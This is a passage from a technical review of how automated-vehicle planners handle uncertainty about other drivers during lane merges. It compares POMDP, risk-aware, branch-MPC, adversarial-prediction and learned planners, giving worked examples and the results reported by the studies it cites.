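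When the style parameters were independent of each other, the omniscient planner reached the lane 9.0 seconds (50%) sooner than the baseline at the same rate of hard braking. When both took 10 seconds on average, the omniscient planner caused 0.40 (50%) fewer hard brakes per trip. The POMDP planner achieved about half of the omniscient planner's improvement over the baseline. Planning as if the most likely particle were correct gave almost no improvement.

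When a single aggressiveness number determined all the driver parameters, both planners that estimated the parameters closed the whole gap. The simulated drivers mostly drove near their desired speed, so the filter could easily estimate that parameter and infer the rest from it. When the correlation between parameters was 0.75, the planners still closed most of the gap.

The 2020 study is larger, with 5,000 simulations for each point on its curves, and it compares more ways of handling uncertainty. The ego vehicle had 1,000 metres to reach the far lane. A run counted as unsafe if any vehicle braked harder than 4 m/s² or dropped below 15 m/s.

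| Planner | What it assumes about other drivers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour | Everyone has the same middling style | Often reaches the lane, with many unsafe runs |
| Naive MDP | Each driver's style changes at random at every step | Can be very safe, but never reaches the lane in more than 80% of runs |
| Mean state | The average of the belief is the true style | Usually beats both of the above, but overconfident |
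| QMDP | Style is uncertain now and known after one step | Better than mean state |
| POMCPOW | Style stays uncertain and observations gradually reveal it | Matches or beats QMDP |
| Omniscient | The true style is known | Upper bound |

Compared with the normal-behaviour and naive planners, POMCPOW typically halved the rate of unsafe runs or raised the success rate by 50%. Correlation between the drivers' parameters made estimation more useful and reduced POMCPOW's lead over the other estimating planners. With fully correlated parameters, mean state, QMDP and POMCPOW all came close to the omniscient planner, so the one needing the least computation would be enough. With independent parameters, QMDP clearly beat mean state, POMCPOW clearly beat QMDP, and all three stayed well short of the omniscient planner.

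The merge numbers help explain why QMDP falls behind. QMDP assumes that the ego will know the other driver's type after its next action, whatever that action is. It therefore values starting to merge at 0.8 instead of 0.36, and it gives the same 0.8 to driving straight on for a second with the indicator off. As a result, QMDP gives no extra value to actions that would reveal the driver's type.

For two of the less accurate planners, a heavier penalty for unsafe events sometimes produced more unsafe runs, even though hard brakes per kilometre fell. Sunberg and Kochenderfer suggest that the heavier penalty made the ego wait longer for an opening, and the extra time on the road gave its poor predictions more chances to go wrong.

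These figures measure hard braking, not collisions, because the driver models always brake in time and the simulation removes any ego action that would lead to a crash.

### Learning whether a driver will let the ego in

The IDM has no parameter for letting someone in. Kruse, Yel and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior*, use an extension that adds one, a cooperation level *c* between 0 and 1. The driver on the main road makes room if

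ego's time to the merge point < *c* × driver's own time to the merge point

If the ego vehicle would arrive in 4 seconds and the driver in 5, the driver makes room when *c* is above 0.8. A driver with *c* = 0 never makes room.

Their planner estimates *c* with a particle filter and feeds the belief to POMCPOW. They compared it with three alternatives in 500 simulated merges each, half with a fully cooperative driver and half with a fully uncooperative one. The starting speeds put the two cars on course to meet at the merge point.

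| Planner | Hard-brake rate, cooperative driver | Hard-brake rate, uncooperative driver |
|---|---|---|
| Learns *c* | 0% | 0% |
| Always assumes *c* = 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Always assumes *c* = 1 | 0.4% | 65.2% |
| Car-following rule with no model of cooperation | 4.0% | 100% |

Assuming that everyone will make room is dangerous, but learning *c* did no better on this measure than always expecting a refusal. The planner that always expected a refusal wasn't slow in these merges either, because it accelerated into the space ahead of the other car. In the running example, a lorry holds the ego at 25 m/s, so the same planner could not do this and would wait. The study therefore shows that the filter can identify uncooperative drivers, but not that identifying them saves time.

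The test was also easy for the filter because every simulated driver was at one end of the scale, and drivers near the middle would be harder to classify. There were no hard brakes in 250 merges, but the true rate could still be about 1%.

### When the ego's own move changes the answer

Many planners first predict how other cars will move, then find a path that avoids them. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues argued in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016) that this makes automated cars defensive and hard for other drivers to interpret. Other drivers respond to what the car does, so a planner can account for their response when choosing an action.

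Game theory offers a way to calculate the response. Sadigh's overview in *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020) describes the encounter as a game in which the ego, as leader, chooses a plan and the human, as follower, takes the action that best serves their own goals given that plan. The planner calculates the human's best reply to each of its options, then picks the option with the best outcome for the ego given that reply. This requires an estimate of the human's goals, which researchers derive from recordings of people driving.

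Suppose that once the ego moves over, one driver assigns a penalty of 2 to slowing down and 5 to following too closely, and so slows down. Another driver, in a hurry, assigns a penalty of 6 to slowing down and keeps going. If the ego stays in its lane, both drivers hold 28 m/s. The difference between them therefore shows only if the ego moves over.

This calculation can produce complex manoeuvres that nobody programmed. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), the simulated car inches into a junction to see whether it can go, or reverses slightly to invite the other car to proceed.

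The weak point is the assignment of roles. A human who speeds up to close the gap is also trying to lead, and expects the automated car to back down. If the automated car assumes that the human will follow, each is relying on the other to give way.

Another objection is ethical. Naumann (2020), in *Probabilistic Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles*, warns that a planner that optimizes only its own reward may learn to force "courtesy" by exploiting other drivers' wish to avoid a crash. Penalizing the planner when others brake hard only partly prevents this, because with a threshold of 4 m/s² it could still repeatedly make people brake at 3 m/s² without penalty.

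Naumann's alternative is a set of rules. The ego signals and may move towards the line within its own lane. If the gap is already safe, even allowing the driver behind extra time to react, the ego changes lane. If the gap will soon be safe without that driver's help, the ego may move further across while it waits. If it needs the driver to make room, it checks repeatedly whether the driver is doing so, and if not, it signals that it has given up and tries another gap. In dense traffic, this may take several attempts.

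### Small moves that test the other driver

Moving towards the line also tests the other driver's style. In *Information Gathering Actions Over Human Internal State* (2016), the Berkeley group had the planner choose such moves deliberately to learn about that style, for example by nudging into a lane. Estimates from these moves were significantly better than estimates from watching alone, in simulation and in a study with human participants.

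A probe is more informative when different kinds of drivers respond to it more differently. In the merge, a non-yielding driver is three times as likely as a yielding one to fail to slow, so one second without slowing raises the belief that the driver is non-yielding from 0.2 to 0.43. If the signal were fainter and many yielding drivers missed it, the ratio might be only 1.2, and the belief would rise to 0.23.

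Moving further across makes the signal stronger but soon becomes dangerous. If the driver accelerates at 1.5 m/s² as soon as the ego begins to drift, the gap shrinks from 30 m to about 26 m after one second, 21 m after two and 14 m after three. During the first second the ego is still inside its own lane and can straighten up. Halfway through a four-second lane change, it is on the line with a car 21 m behind closing at 6 m/s, and is no longer just testing the driver's response. Probing is also least safe with a driver who isn't looking. Such a driver won't slow down even if the ego has gone too far, and the planner may mistake this for a refusal to yield.

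The planner must therefore decide when to stop probing as well as how. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, describe a controller that bases both decisions on one number, which they call clarity:

clarity = 1 / (1 + variance of the estimated driver trait)

Clarity approaches 1 as the estimate becomes more certain. The controller's objective includes a penalty of 1 minus clarity, which encourages moves that reveal more about the driver. This incentive weakens as the estimate improves. Raising precision (1 divided by the variance) from 1 to 2 lifts clarity from 0.50 to 0.67, but raising it from 4 to 5 lifts clarity only from 0.80 to 0.83. The safety margin grows in proportion to the variance, and the controller applies it to the average of the worst 5% of predicted outcomes, a measure known as conditional value at risk. The ego vehicle therefore keeps more distance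 while probing a driver whose style is still uncertain.

In 500 simulated merges, the controller succeeded in 94.6% and collided in 1.2%. The best of four alternative methods succeeded in 92.6% and collided in 1.4%. The difference is ten successes and one collision, which could easily be due to chance. The alternative finished sooner on average, in 5.5 seconds compared with the controller's 6.0. The researchers ran it with its published settings but tuned the other three methods to the test. Those three collided in 1.6% to 3.2% of merges.

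A comparison of reduced versions of the controller is more revealing. It covers 2,880 runs in merges and at junctions.

| Version | Success | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats its best estimate as certain | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.0 s |
| Fixed safety margin | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.9 s |
| Probes, without the adaptive margin | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.2 s |
| Full controller | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.6 s |

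Probing without the adaptive margin led to about four times as many collisions as driving with a fixed margin. Adding the adaptive margin more than halved the collisions, but the cautious fixed-margin version still had the fewest. The full controller saves over two seconds per manoeuvre but has a higher collision rate, which Wang and colleagues call a favourable balance. A safety assessor might disagree, since even a 0.5% collision rate would be intolerable on a real road.

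### Too little time to watch and to compute

Sunberg and Kochenderfer's ego vehicle has 1,000 metres to cross the motorway, which takes over half a minute at normal speeds, and it can observe its neighbours throughout. In the merge, the informative period starts when the ego signals and ends when it can no longer withdraw easily, perhaps two seconds later. At one update every 0.75 seconds, that allows only two or three updates, so the final belief will depend heavily on the prior. Developers therefore need a good estimate of how often drivers refuse at places like this one.

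Computing takes up some of the same time. The clarity-aware controller needed 0.32 seconds to solve each merge problem and 0.65 seconds at junctions, both longer than its simulation's 0.1-second time step. At 28 m/s, the other car travels 9 m in 0.32 seconds.

*Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a much faster planner, which searches 64 sampled futures in parallel on a server processor. Planning took 14 milliseconds, compared with 259 and 503 for two earlier POMDP planners on the same hardware. With the predictor included, the new planner took 65 milliseconds. In difficult scenes from nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded driving, it scored 84.2 with responsive traffic, compared with 82.8 and 83.1 for the slower planners.

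The speed depends on two simplifications. Vec-QMDP makes the QMDP assumption that uncertainty disappears after the first action, which here lasts two seconds. During the search, every other road user also follows a path fixed in advance, so none of the 64 futures includes a driver who eases off on seeing the ego drift across. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot fully plan how to gather information. These limits may matter little for keeping clear of traffic, but in the merge the ego most needs to anticipate the other driver's reaction.

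### When the driver model is wrong

Sunberg and Kochenderfer tested a planner with wrong assumptions about driving style. Assuming the wrong correlation between parameters reduced performance only a little. Performance fell considerably when the assumed range was too narrow, as when real time gaps ran from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds but the planner assumed 1.0 to 2.0, with the real ranges of the other parameters widened in the same way. Too wide a range barely reduced performance, so they recommend starting with a generous one.

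In those tests, however, only the parameter values were wrong, because the simulated drivers followed the same equations the planner used, the IDM and MOBIL. Real drivers do not follow these equations, and they deviate most just after a cut-in, when the IDM greatly overestimates how hard they brake.

That mismatch can corrupt the belief. Suppose the ego has moved over and an ordinary driver eases off at 0.2 m/s². After 0.75 seconds the driver has lost about 0.15 m/s. The aggressive particle predicted a loss of 2.3 m/s, and the timid one, at the braking limit, predicted 6 m/s. Both predictions are badly wrong, but the bell-curve weighting makes the aggressive particle's weight more than 10²⁴ times larger. Because the filter compares particles only with each other, it assigns a probability of nearly 1 that this considerate driver is aggressive. Developers can catch this error by also checking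 how well the best particle fits, and widening the belief if the fit is poor.

Models learned from data can also lose accuracy in a new place. Qiu and colleagues trained a system that uses driving style and a cooperation score to judge whether a car should change lane. It matched the recorded driver's choice in 96.98% of cases on the American NGSIM data, but in 82.28% on the German highD recordings without retraining.

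Another common assumption is that the driver does not change during the encounter. Kruse and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) all make it. In Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu's *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026), the belief covers a fixed list of intentions, and the numbers describing how drivers act on each intention are set beforehand. None of these methods can readily represent a driver who meant to yield, felt pushed by the ego vehicle's probe, and decided not to.

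The simulated tests largely share these assumptions with the planners. Kruse and colleagues' simulated drivers follow the same cooperation rule that the filter fits, and Sunberg and Kochenderfer name their driver model as the main weakness of their study. The comparisons are still useful for ranking planners, since all of them face the same drivers. The size of the benefit is less certain, because a filter works best when its particles include the driver's true style. The Berkeley group's human studies avoid that problem because real people supplied the reactions. These studies support probing as a way to learn about a driver, but they do not establish that a car can merge safely using what it learns.

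## Choosing a plan when several futures are possible

Given an estimated 20% chance that the other driver will not yield, the planner needs a rule for choosing an action. It could plan only for the more likely response, which would send the ego vehicle into the gap. It could also require a plan that is safe for both responses, which would keep the ego vehicle in its lane however small the chance that the other driver will not yield. Most of the rules that researchers have proposed fall between these two.

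### Scoring a plan against more than one future

Suppose the ego vehicle in the merge can merge now, wait, or edge towards the line while keeping the option to abort. The table gives each plan an invented penalty for each response, covering delay, discomfort and danger. The last three columns combine the two penalties in different ways.

| Plan | Driver yields | Driver does not yield | Expected cost | CVaR, worst half | CVaR, worst fifth |
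|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge now | 1 | 20 | 4.8 | 8.6 | 20 |
| Edge forward | 2 | 7 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7 |
| Wait | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6 |

Expected cost weights the cost in each future by that future's probability:

expected cost = *p*₁*J*₁ + *p*₂*J*₂ + …

Here *pᵢ* is the probability of future *i* and *Jᵢ* is the plan's cost in that future. Edging forward has an expected cost of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 3.0, the lowest of the three plans.

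An average can hide a rare disaster behind many good outcomes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which the probing controller described earlier used for its safety margin, is the mean of the worst outcomes only. For the worst share *α* of outcomes, the formula is

CVaR = minimum over *z* of [*z* + E(max(*J* − *z*, 0)) / *α*]

where E means the expected value. In the merge, the driver refuses in exactly a fifth of cases, so the worst fifth contains nothing but refusals. Edging forward then scores 7, and waiting wins with 6. The worst half also includes some cases in which the driver yields, so edging scores (0.2 × 7 + 0.3 × 2) / 0.5 = 4.0 and wins again. At *α* = 1, CVaR is the same as expected cost. As *α* approaches zero, it becomes the cost of the single worst outcome.

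*Interactive multi-modal motion planning with Branch Model Predictive Control* (Chen, Rosolia and colleagues, 2021) calls *α* a "tuning knob". In the paper's simulation, the ego vehicle had to overtake a car that might pull out in front of it. With *α* at 0.9, the ego vehicle nudged forward until the predicted chance of the car pulling out was very low, then overtook. With *α* at 0.1, it stayed behind, much like a planner that had to avoid every possible path of the other car.

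A chance constraint works as a limit instead of a score. The planner considers a plan only if

P(plan turns out unsafe) ≤ *δ*

and then picks the cheapest plan that passes. If a refusal makes merging now unsafe, that plan has a 20% chance of being unsafe and fails a 5% limit. Suppose the ego aborts too late in one refusal out of ten. Edging forward is then unsafe with a probability of 2%, and it passes.

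A chance constraint ignores how bad the unsafe outcome is. With a 25% limit, merging now would pass whether a refusal cost 20 or 2,000, but that increase in cost would raise CVaR over the worst quarter from 16.2 to about 1,600.

### When the 20% may be wrong

Suppose the ego vehicle has no room to edge forward and must either merge or wait. At a 20% chance of refusal, merging has an expected penalty of 4.8, compared with 6 for waiting, so merging is better. At 40%, the expected penalty for merging rises to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 20 = 8.6, and waiting becomes the better choice. The break-even point is about 26%, so a fairly small error in the forecast can reverse the decision.

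A planner can allow for such errors by choosing the plan with the lowest cost under the least favourable probabilities it considers plausible:

minimum over plans of [maximum over *q* in *A* of (*q*₁*J*₁ + *q*₂*J*₂ + …)]

The ambiguity set *A* contains every set of probabilities *q* that the planner considers. If *A* includes every probability of refusal up to 40%, merging now scores 8.6 and the ego vehicle waits.

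One common ambiguity set lets each probability grow to at most *pᵢ*/*α*. With *α* = 0.5, the chance of refusal can double from 20% to 40%, and the three plans score 8.6, 4.0 and 6.0. These are also their CVaR scores over the worst half, because the two calculations are the same for this set. An engineer worried about bad outcomes and one who distrusts the predictor can therefore end up with identical planners. However, if the predictor gives a response zero probability, dividing by *α* still gives zero, so no value of *α* makes the planner account for that response.

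*Combining Belief Function Theory and Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Multi-Modal Uncertainty* (Benciolini, Yan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that shows how undecided evidence can be handled. Applied to the merge, suppose 0.4 of the evidence supports yielding, 0.1 supports refusing, and 0.5 cannot distinguish them. Scaling up the first two figures gives 80% for yielding and 20% for refusing, which hides the fact that half the evidence is undecided. The paper's method divides the undecided half between the two responses, giving the larger part to the one with less support, so yielding gets 60% and refusing gets 40%.

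Several planning rules were tested in one simulated motorway scene, in which another vehicle moved from the left lane into the middle lane as the ego vehicle was overtaking. When the ego vehicle planned only for the likeliest paths, it ended up too close to the other vehicle as that vehicle moved over. When it guarded equally against every path, it never overtook. With the scaled-up probabilities, its plan kept changing, and at the end it had to move left to avoid a collision. With the widened probabilities, it overtook and returned to the right lane. Because this was a single scripted scene, the results don't show how often each rule would fail.

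### Planning again at every step

Many of these planners use model predictive control (MPC). At each step, the planner looks for the sequence of controls that minimises

*h*(*x*₀, *u*₀) + *h*(*x*₁, *u*₁) + … + *h*(*x*ₙ₋₁, *u*ₙ₋₁) + *V*(*x*ₙ)

where *xₖ* is the predicted state of the traffic at step *k*, *uₖ* is the ego's acceleration and steering, *h* is the cost of one step and *V* is the cost of where the plan ends. A motion model links each state to the next, and the plan must respect limits such as maximum braking and the edge of the road. The ego carries out only the first control, takes new measurements and plans again. In Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, each plan covers 40 steps of 0.1 seconds.

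Ordinary MPC produces a single path. To be safe whether or not the driver yields, that path must remain safe under both responses for the full four seconds. This is stricter than necessary, because the ego vehicle will detect the driver's response long before the four seconds end.

Branch MPC plans a tree instead. The ego's controls are the same in every future up to a branching time, and after that each future has its own controls. The planner minimises the probability-weighted cost of the tree. Edging forward in the merge is one such plan. The ego drifts towards the line in either case, then completes the lane change in one branch and straightens up in the other.

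The POMDP search described earlier finds similar plans, but it also calculates how much each action would reveal about the driver. Branch MPC usually assumes that the driver's intention will be clear by the branching time, whatever the ego vehicle does. Chen and colleagues partly remove this limitation by letting the probabilities depend on the ego vehicle's planned path, which is why their ego vehicle nudged forward.

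### When to branch

Suppose it takes 1.5 seconds to tell whether the driver is yielding, but the planner assumes 0.5 seconds. If the driver refuses, the plan is for the ego to turn back after half a second, while it is still well inside its own lane. The opening shared by both plans, for yielding and for refusal, can therefore be the start of a full lane change. After half a second it is still unclear whether the driver is yielding, so the new plan postpones the decision by another half second. By 1.5 seconds the ego is nearly on the lane line.

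If the planner sets the branching time at 1.5 seconds, the first 1.5 seconds of its plan must leave the ego vehicle able to either merge or turn back. The vehicle therefore moves across more gently until it has the information to choose.

*RACP* (Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect at a simulated T-junction, with 100 runs for each branching time. The highest risk across runs rose as the branching time became shorter. At 2.0 seconds or less, the planner sometimes found no plan within its risk limit, and the ego then drove the least risky plan available. A chance constraint therefore limits risk only when at least one available plan satisfies it.

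Branching can also come too late. In one of Bouzidi and colleagues' junction scenes, the planner needed 1.7 seconds to be confident about the other road users, but the ego vehicle could keep both of its continuations open for only 0.9 seconds. The planner replaced the faster continuation with a more cautious one, which gave it enough time to decide. A version without this step failed to cross safely.

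The best branching time depends on the scene. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, describes planners that choose the branching time together with the path. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) uses several branching times because different drivers' intentions can become clear at different moments.

### What branching gains

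Bouzidi and colleagues compared planners in 100 random merges among three other vehicles.

| Planner | Merged | Aborted | Collided | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One path, likeliest future only | 87% | 7% | 6% | 6.8 m/s |
| One path, safe for the four likeliest futures | 87% | 13% | 0% | 6.4 m/s |
| Branches for the four likeliest futures | 92% | 7% | 1% | 7.8 m/s |
| Two branches, similar futures grouped | 96% | 4% | 0% | 8.2 m/s |

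Of the two planners with no collisions, the branching planner gave up on 4 merges and the other gave up on 13. Branching therefore reduced the number of merges abandoned out of caution without any visible loss of safety, although no collisions in 100 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. The simulated drivers also followed the IDM, so none of them could speed up in response to the ego vehicle's indicator.

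The number of possible futures multiplies with each added vehicle. The predictor in these tests gives six paths per vehicle, so three vehicles have 216 combinations. The planner groups futures into the same branch if they leave the ego vehicle nearly the same free space. Grouping cut the computing time from 233 milliseconds to 64. Adding a third branch did not raise the success rate.

Mustafa and colleagues found a similar pattern at their T-junction. The ego vehicle covered 83 m with a single path that was safe for every future, 91 m with their branching planner, and 97 m with a planner that considered only the most likely future. Only the last planner had collisions. The branching planner, however, came closer to other vehicles than the single safe path did, within 1.6 m on average compared with 2.1 m, and it sometimes had to brake harder because it decided later.

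### Branching with distrusted probabilities

Zhang, Pantazis and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Risk-aware Branch MPC for Automated Driving*, combined branching with an ambiguity set. In their main scene, the ego vehicle turns left at a junction without traffic lights, facing two vehicles that may each yield or keep going, so there are four possible futures and a branch for each.

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm alternates between two steps. The first improves the ego's plan for the current probabilities, and the second shifts probability towards the branches where the plan performs worst, as far as the ambiguity set allows. The algorithm stops when neither the plan nor the probabilities change much. An earlier method, MARC, sometimes failed to converge because the probabilities jumped back and forth between extremes. To prevent this, they added a term that pulls the probabilities towards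 equality and fades as the calculation proceeds.

The algorithm was tested from 500 starting positions in each of two junction scenes. Each future was given a probability of 25%, which could rise to about 42%.

| Method | Runs that settled on a plan | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 100% and 99.8% | 26 and 53 ms |
| MARC | 90.6% and 95.2% | 37 and 60 ms |
| Dual MPC, based on Chen and colleagues' formulation | 100% and 100% | 1,301 and 1,521 ms |

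This comparison shows that a planner can account for doubtful probabilities quickly enough to use on the road. It does not show that the ego vehicle is safer, because the study reports no collision rates or distances covered. The driving evidence is limited to speeds in one scene. The risk-aware vehicle was slower than one using an ordinary branching planner for the first three seconds, then faster, and the speeds matched after seven seconds. It slowed more when *α* was 0.1 than when it was 0.8. The other driver yielded, so the run shows how caution slowed the vehicle at first, but not that it prevented a crash.

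The test was also somewhat harder than the planner assumed, because the planner's tree branched after 0.5 seconds but the simulation revealed the other drivers' intentions only after one second.

### Adding an adversary to the forecast

Reweighting cannot help if the dangerous path is missing from the forecast. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* (Zhao and Soatto, 2025) addresses this by generating dangerous paths on purpose. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a realistic sample by removing the noise in small steps. The model was trained on about 160,000 recorded scenes to predict how road users move.

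For each plan the ego is considering, the model produces some ordinary predictions and some adversarial ones. To make the adversarial ones, the method adds a push at each step that moves the nearest road user's path towards the ego's. The model's training still favours realistic movement, so the result should look like something a person might do. The planner then calculates

score = (1 − *w*) × (expected cost, ordinary predictions) + *w* × (expected cost, adversarial predictions)

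with *w* = 0.8, or eight adversarial predictions out of ten. *CoPlanner* (2025), another planner that uses a diffusion model, gives all its generated futures equal weight and has no adversarial ones, so a rare response counts only as often as the model happens to produce it.

Zhao and Soatto tested their planner in simulated scenes with a pedestrian who steps into the road or a driver who runs a red light. The automated car must slow down for a fast pedestrian but speed up slightly and pass ahead of a slow one, because braking would bring it to the crossing point just as the slow pedestrian gets there. A run scores zero if the car has an at-fault collision, makes too little progress or leaves the road. Otherwise, it is scored out of 100 on measures such as progress, comfort and time to collision.

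| Scoring rule | All scenes | Fast pedestrian | Slow pedestrian | Red light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others hold constant velocity | 66.2 | 53.3 | 82.8 | 64.3 |
| Expected cost | 79.5 | 59.2 | 100.0 | 79.2 |
| CVaR, worst half | 83.5 | 68.3 | 100.0 | 87.2 |
| Worst prediction only | 79.4 | 91.9 | 49.0 | 86.5 |
| No predicted collisions allowed | 81.6 | 74.4 | 92.8 | 78.7 |
| Up to 10% predicted collisions | 81.8 | 71.3 | 100.0 | 79.2 |
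| Ordinary and adversarial mixture | 86.6 | 74.2 | 100.0 | 87.2 |

The pedestrian columns come from scenes with no other traffic, while the overall score also covers scenes with several vehicles. The study does not report collisions and progress separately, so a score of 74.2 could reflect crashes, stalling or both.

The mixture has the best overall score. Planning for the worst prediction does far better than the mixture against the fast pedestrian but fails against the slow one, where its score falls to 49.0. The mixture avoids that failure because it always includes the ordinary predictions. When Zhao and Soatto used only adversarial predictions, the score in the single-pedestrian scenes fell from 87.1 to 62.1.

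However, the CVaR planner received only ordinary predictions, so some of the mixture's advantage may come from the adversarial paths and not from averaging over them. Giving the CVaR planner the same adversarial paths would make the comparison fairer. On the standard benchmark, which has few such emergencies, the existing planners all scored between 91 and 92.

The weight *w* is also a choice about risk, since far fewer than 80% of pedestrians walk into the path of a car. In the merge, if every adversarial prediction is a refusal, edging forward scores 0.2 × 3.0 + 0.8 × 7 = 6.2 at *w* = 0.8, so the ego waits. At *w* = 0.6 it scores 5.4, so the ego edges forward. Both weights scored 87.1 in the single-pedestrian scenes, so an engineer could not use those tests to choose between them for a motorway.

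### Who sets the risk, and how it adds up

In these studies, the researchers set the risk level. Mustafa and colleagues chose 5% because it balanced safety and efficiency well in their tests. Cooke, Lingam and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating uncertainty*, treat the choice of risk measure as a design decision and point out that it also determines who bears the risk. A strategy that protects the ego's passengers can increase the danger to pedestrians and cyclists. In the merge, the ego's passengers save time if it merges early, but the other driver shares the danger without having agreed to it.

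The costs also set the risk level, though less visibly than *α* or *δ*. Raising the cost of a refused merge from 20 to 30 lowers the break-even chance of refusal for merging at once from 26% to 17%. At a 20% chance of refusal, a planner that can only merge or wait would then switch from merging to waiting, although nobody has changed its official risk setting.

A small risk in each manoeuvre also becomes a large one over many. If each merge has a collision probability *ε*, and the merges are independent, the probability of at least one collision in *n* merges is

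1 − (1 − *ε*)ⁿ

If *ε* is 0.1% per merge and a journey has ten merges, the chance of a collision is about 1% per journey. A person who makes two such journeys a day could expect a collision about every 50 days. Keeping the risk below one in a million per journey would require a limit of about one in ten million per merge. Planners have no good way to check such a limit, because ten sampled predictions cannot measure a probability below 10% and recordings such as highD contain too few extreme events.

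The 5% limit in Mustafa and colleagues' planner applies to the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity, at the riskiest single time step rather than over the whole plan, so it is not a crash rate. The true risk may be far lower, because the planner continually revises its plan and many predicted conflicts disappear once the other driver responds, but it can't be calculated from the limit alone. The true risk also depends on whether the predicted probabilities match what drivers do. If the predictor underestimates how often drivers refuse to yield at one kind of junction, the automated vehicle takes too much risk every time it passes through one.

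### The objection that caution goes too far

Robotics researchers call the extreme case the "frozen robot" problem. In a crowd, every path might lead to a collision, so a robot that must rule out any collision stands still. Cooke and colleagues give the example of an automated car on its way to the airport that keeps skipping its motorway exit to stay far from other vehicles. In Mustafa and colleagues' tests, the planner that guarded against every future never completed the overtaking manoeuvre, and in Bouzidi and colleagues' tests, such a planner aborted 13% of merges.

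Branching answers much of this objection, because much of the excess caution came from forcing one path to suit every future. A planner that can switch paths later can make progress without accepting more danger. Limits on probability and moderate values of *α* also restore progress, but they allow some risk, and their benefit depends on the quality of the forecast. Some engineers would rather avoid that dependence and guarantee an escape without using probabilities.

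Another reply is that planners are often too cautious because they underestimate the cost of waiting. In the table, waiting costs 6 whatever the other driver does. But slowing down to wait can make the next merge more dangerous, as in the earlier example. If that danger raises the cost of waiting to 8, edging forward is the better choice even under CVaR over the worst fifth, where its cost is 7.

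## Planners that learn from recorded and simulated driving

The planners described so far use numbers that an engineer can read, such as a 20% chance that a driver will not yield. Most planners that learn from recordings or practice contain no such number, so they have to account for different driving styles in another way. In imitation learning, where a network copies recorded drivers, the variety of styles comes from the recordings. In reinforcement learning, where a network improves by trial and error in simulation, it comes from the simulated drivers. A planner can also represent this variety by producing several possible paths. End-to-end models, which map sensor data directly to a path, use the same kinds of training.

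### Copying recorded drivers

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. Developers divide recordings into short moments and store what each driver faced, such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars, together with what the driver did next. A neural network reads the situation and gives each possible action a probability. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average of

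−log(probability given to the driver's actual action)

If the recorded driver moved over, the penalty is 0.69 if the network had given that action a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it had given 0.9. On the road, several times a second, the network receives the current situation as input and the car carries out an action to which the network gives a high probability.

This procedure does not identify who was driving. If 80% of the recorded drivers in the ego vehicle's position moved over and 20% waited, the network learns those proportions. Unless the recording includes the car behind speeding up, the network cannot distinguish timid drivers who waited from ordinary drivers who saw that car and waited because of it.

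Some networks output a single path instead and, like single-path predictors, average over what people might do, because training minimises the path's squared distance from the recorded one. Suppose half the recorded drivers moved 3.5 m sideways into the next lane within four seconds, and half stayed where they were. The single path with the lowest average error moves 1.75 m sideways, which leaves the car straddling the line. Its average squared error is 3.1 m², compared with 6.1 m² for either changing lanes or staying put.

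A planner that produces several paths avoids averaging them but must still choose one. *SUPER-AD* (Ryu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a camera-based planner that generates several candidate paths and favours those that stay on surfaces it classifies as drivable with high confidence. This helps a car that might otherwise leave the road. In the merge, however, moving over and waiting both keep the ego on drivable tarmac, so the method gives no basis for choosing between them.

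A second failure builds up over time. If small steering errors carry the car 2 cm off course every tenth of a second, it is 60 cm off after three seconds. Few recorded drivers have ever been there, so the network has few examples of how to get back, and its next error is likely to be larger. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) illustrates this with a car that starts near the edge of the road. The model steered too little and drifted off when trained by imitation, but slowed down and returned to its lane when trained in simulation. In the merge, the equivalent is a car already on the lane line with a non-yielding driver 21 m behind. Careful drivers rarely get into that position, so recordings contain few examples of how to get out of it.

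More training data covers more situations. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, 2026) tested an imitation model called SMART among replayed traffic. It caused a collision in 25% of scenes when trained on ten minutes of recordings, 3.3% when trained on 30 hours, and 1.6% when trained on 52 days.

### Practising against copies of itself

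In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions in a simulator, receives a reward or penalty, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that were rewarded. It makes its own mistakes, so it practises recovering from them. But if the simulated drivers all follow the IDM, none of them ever closes a gap on purpose, so the planner learns to assume that drivers never do.

In self-play, the same network drives every vehicle, so the traffic becomes more skilled as the planner does. Apple's researchers took this furthest in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), which trained a network without any data from human driving. Their simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 worlds in parallel, each with up to 150 road users. One training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics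 processors. At the study's price of under $5 per million km, the run cost less than $8,000.

Copies of the network with identical rewards would make the traffic uniform, so the researchers varied the reward between vehicles. Each reward is a weighted sum of terms for reaching the vehicle's goal, avoiding collisions, keeping to its lane, obeying signals and driving smoothly. The simulator draws the weights at random for each vehicle and gives them to the network as an input, so one network learns many styles. Some vehicles drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic.

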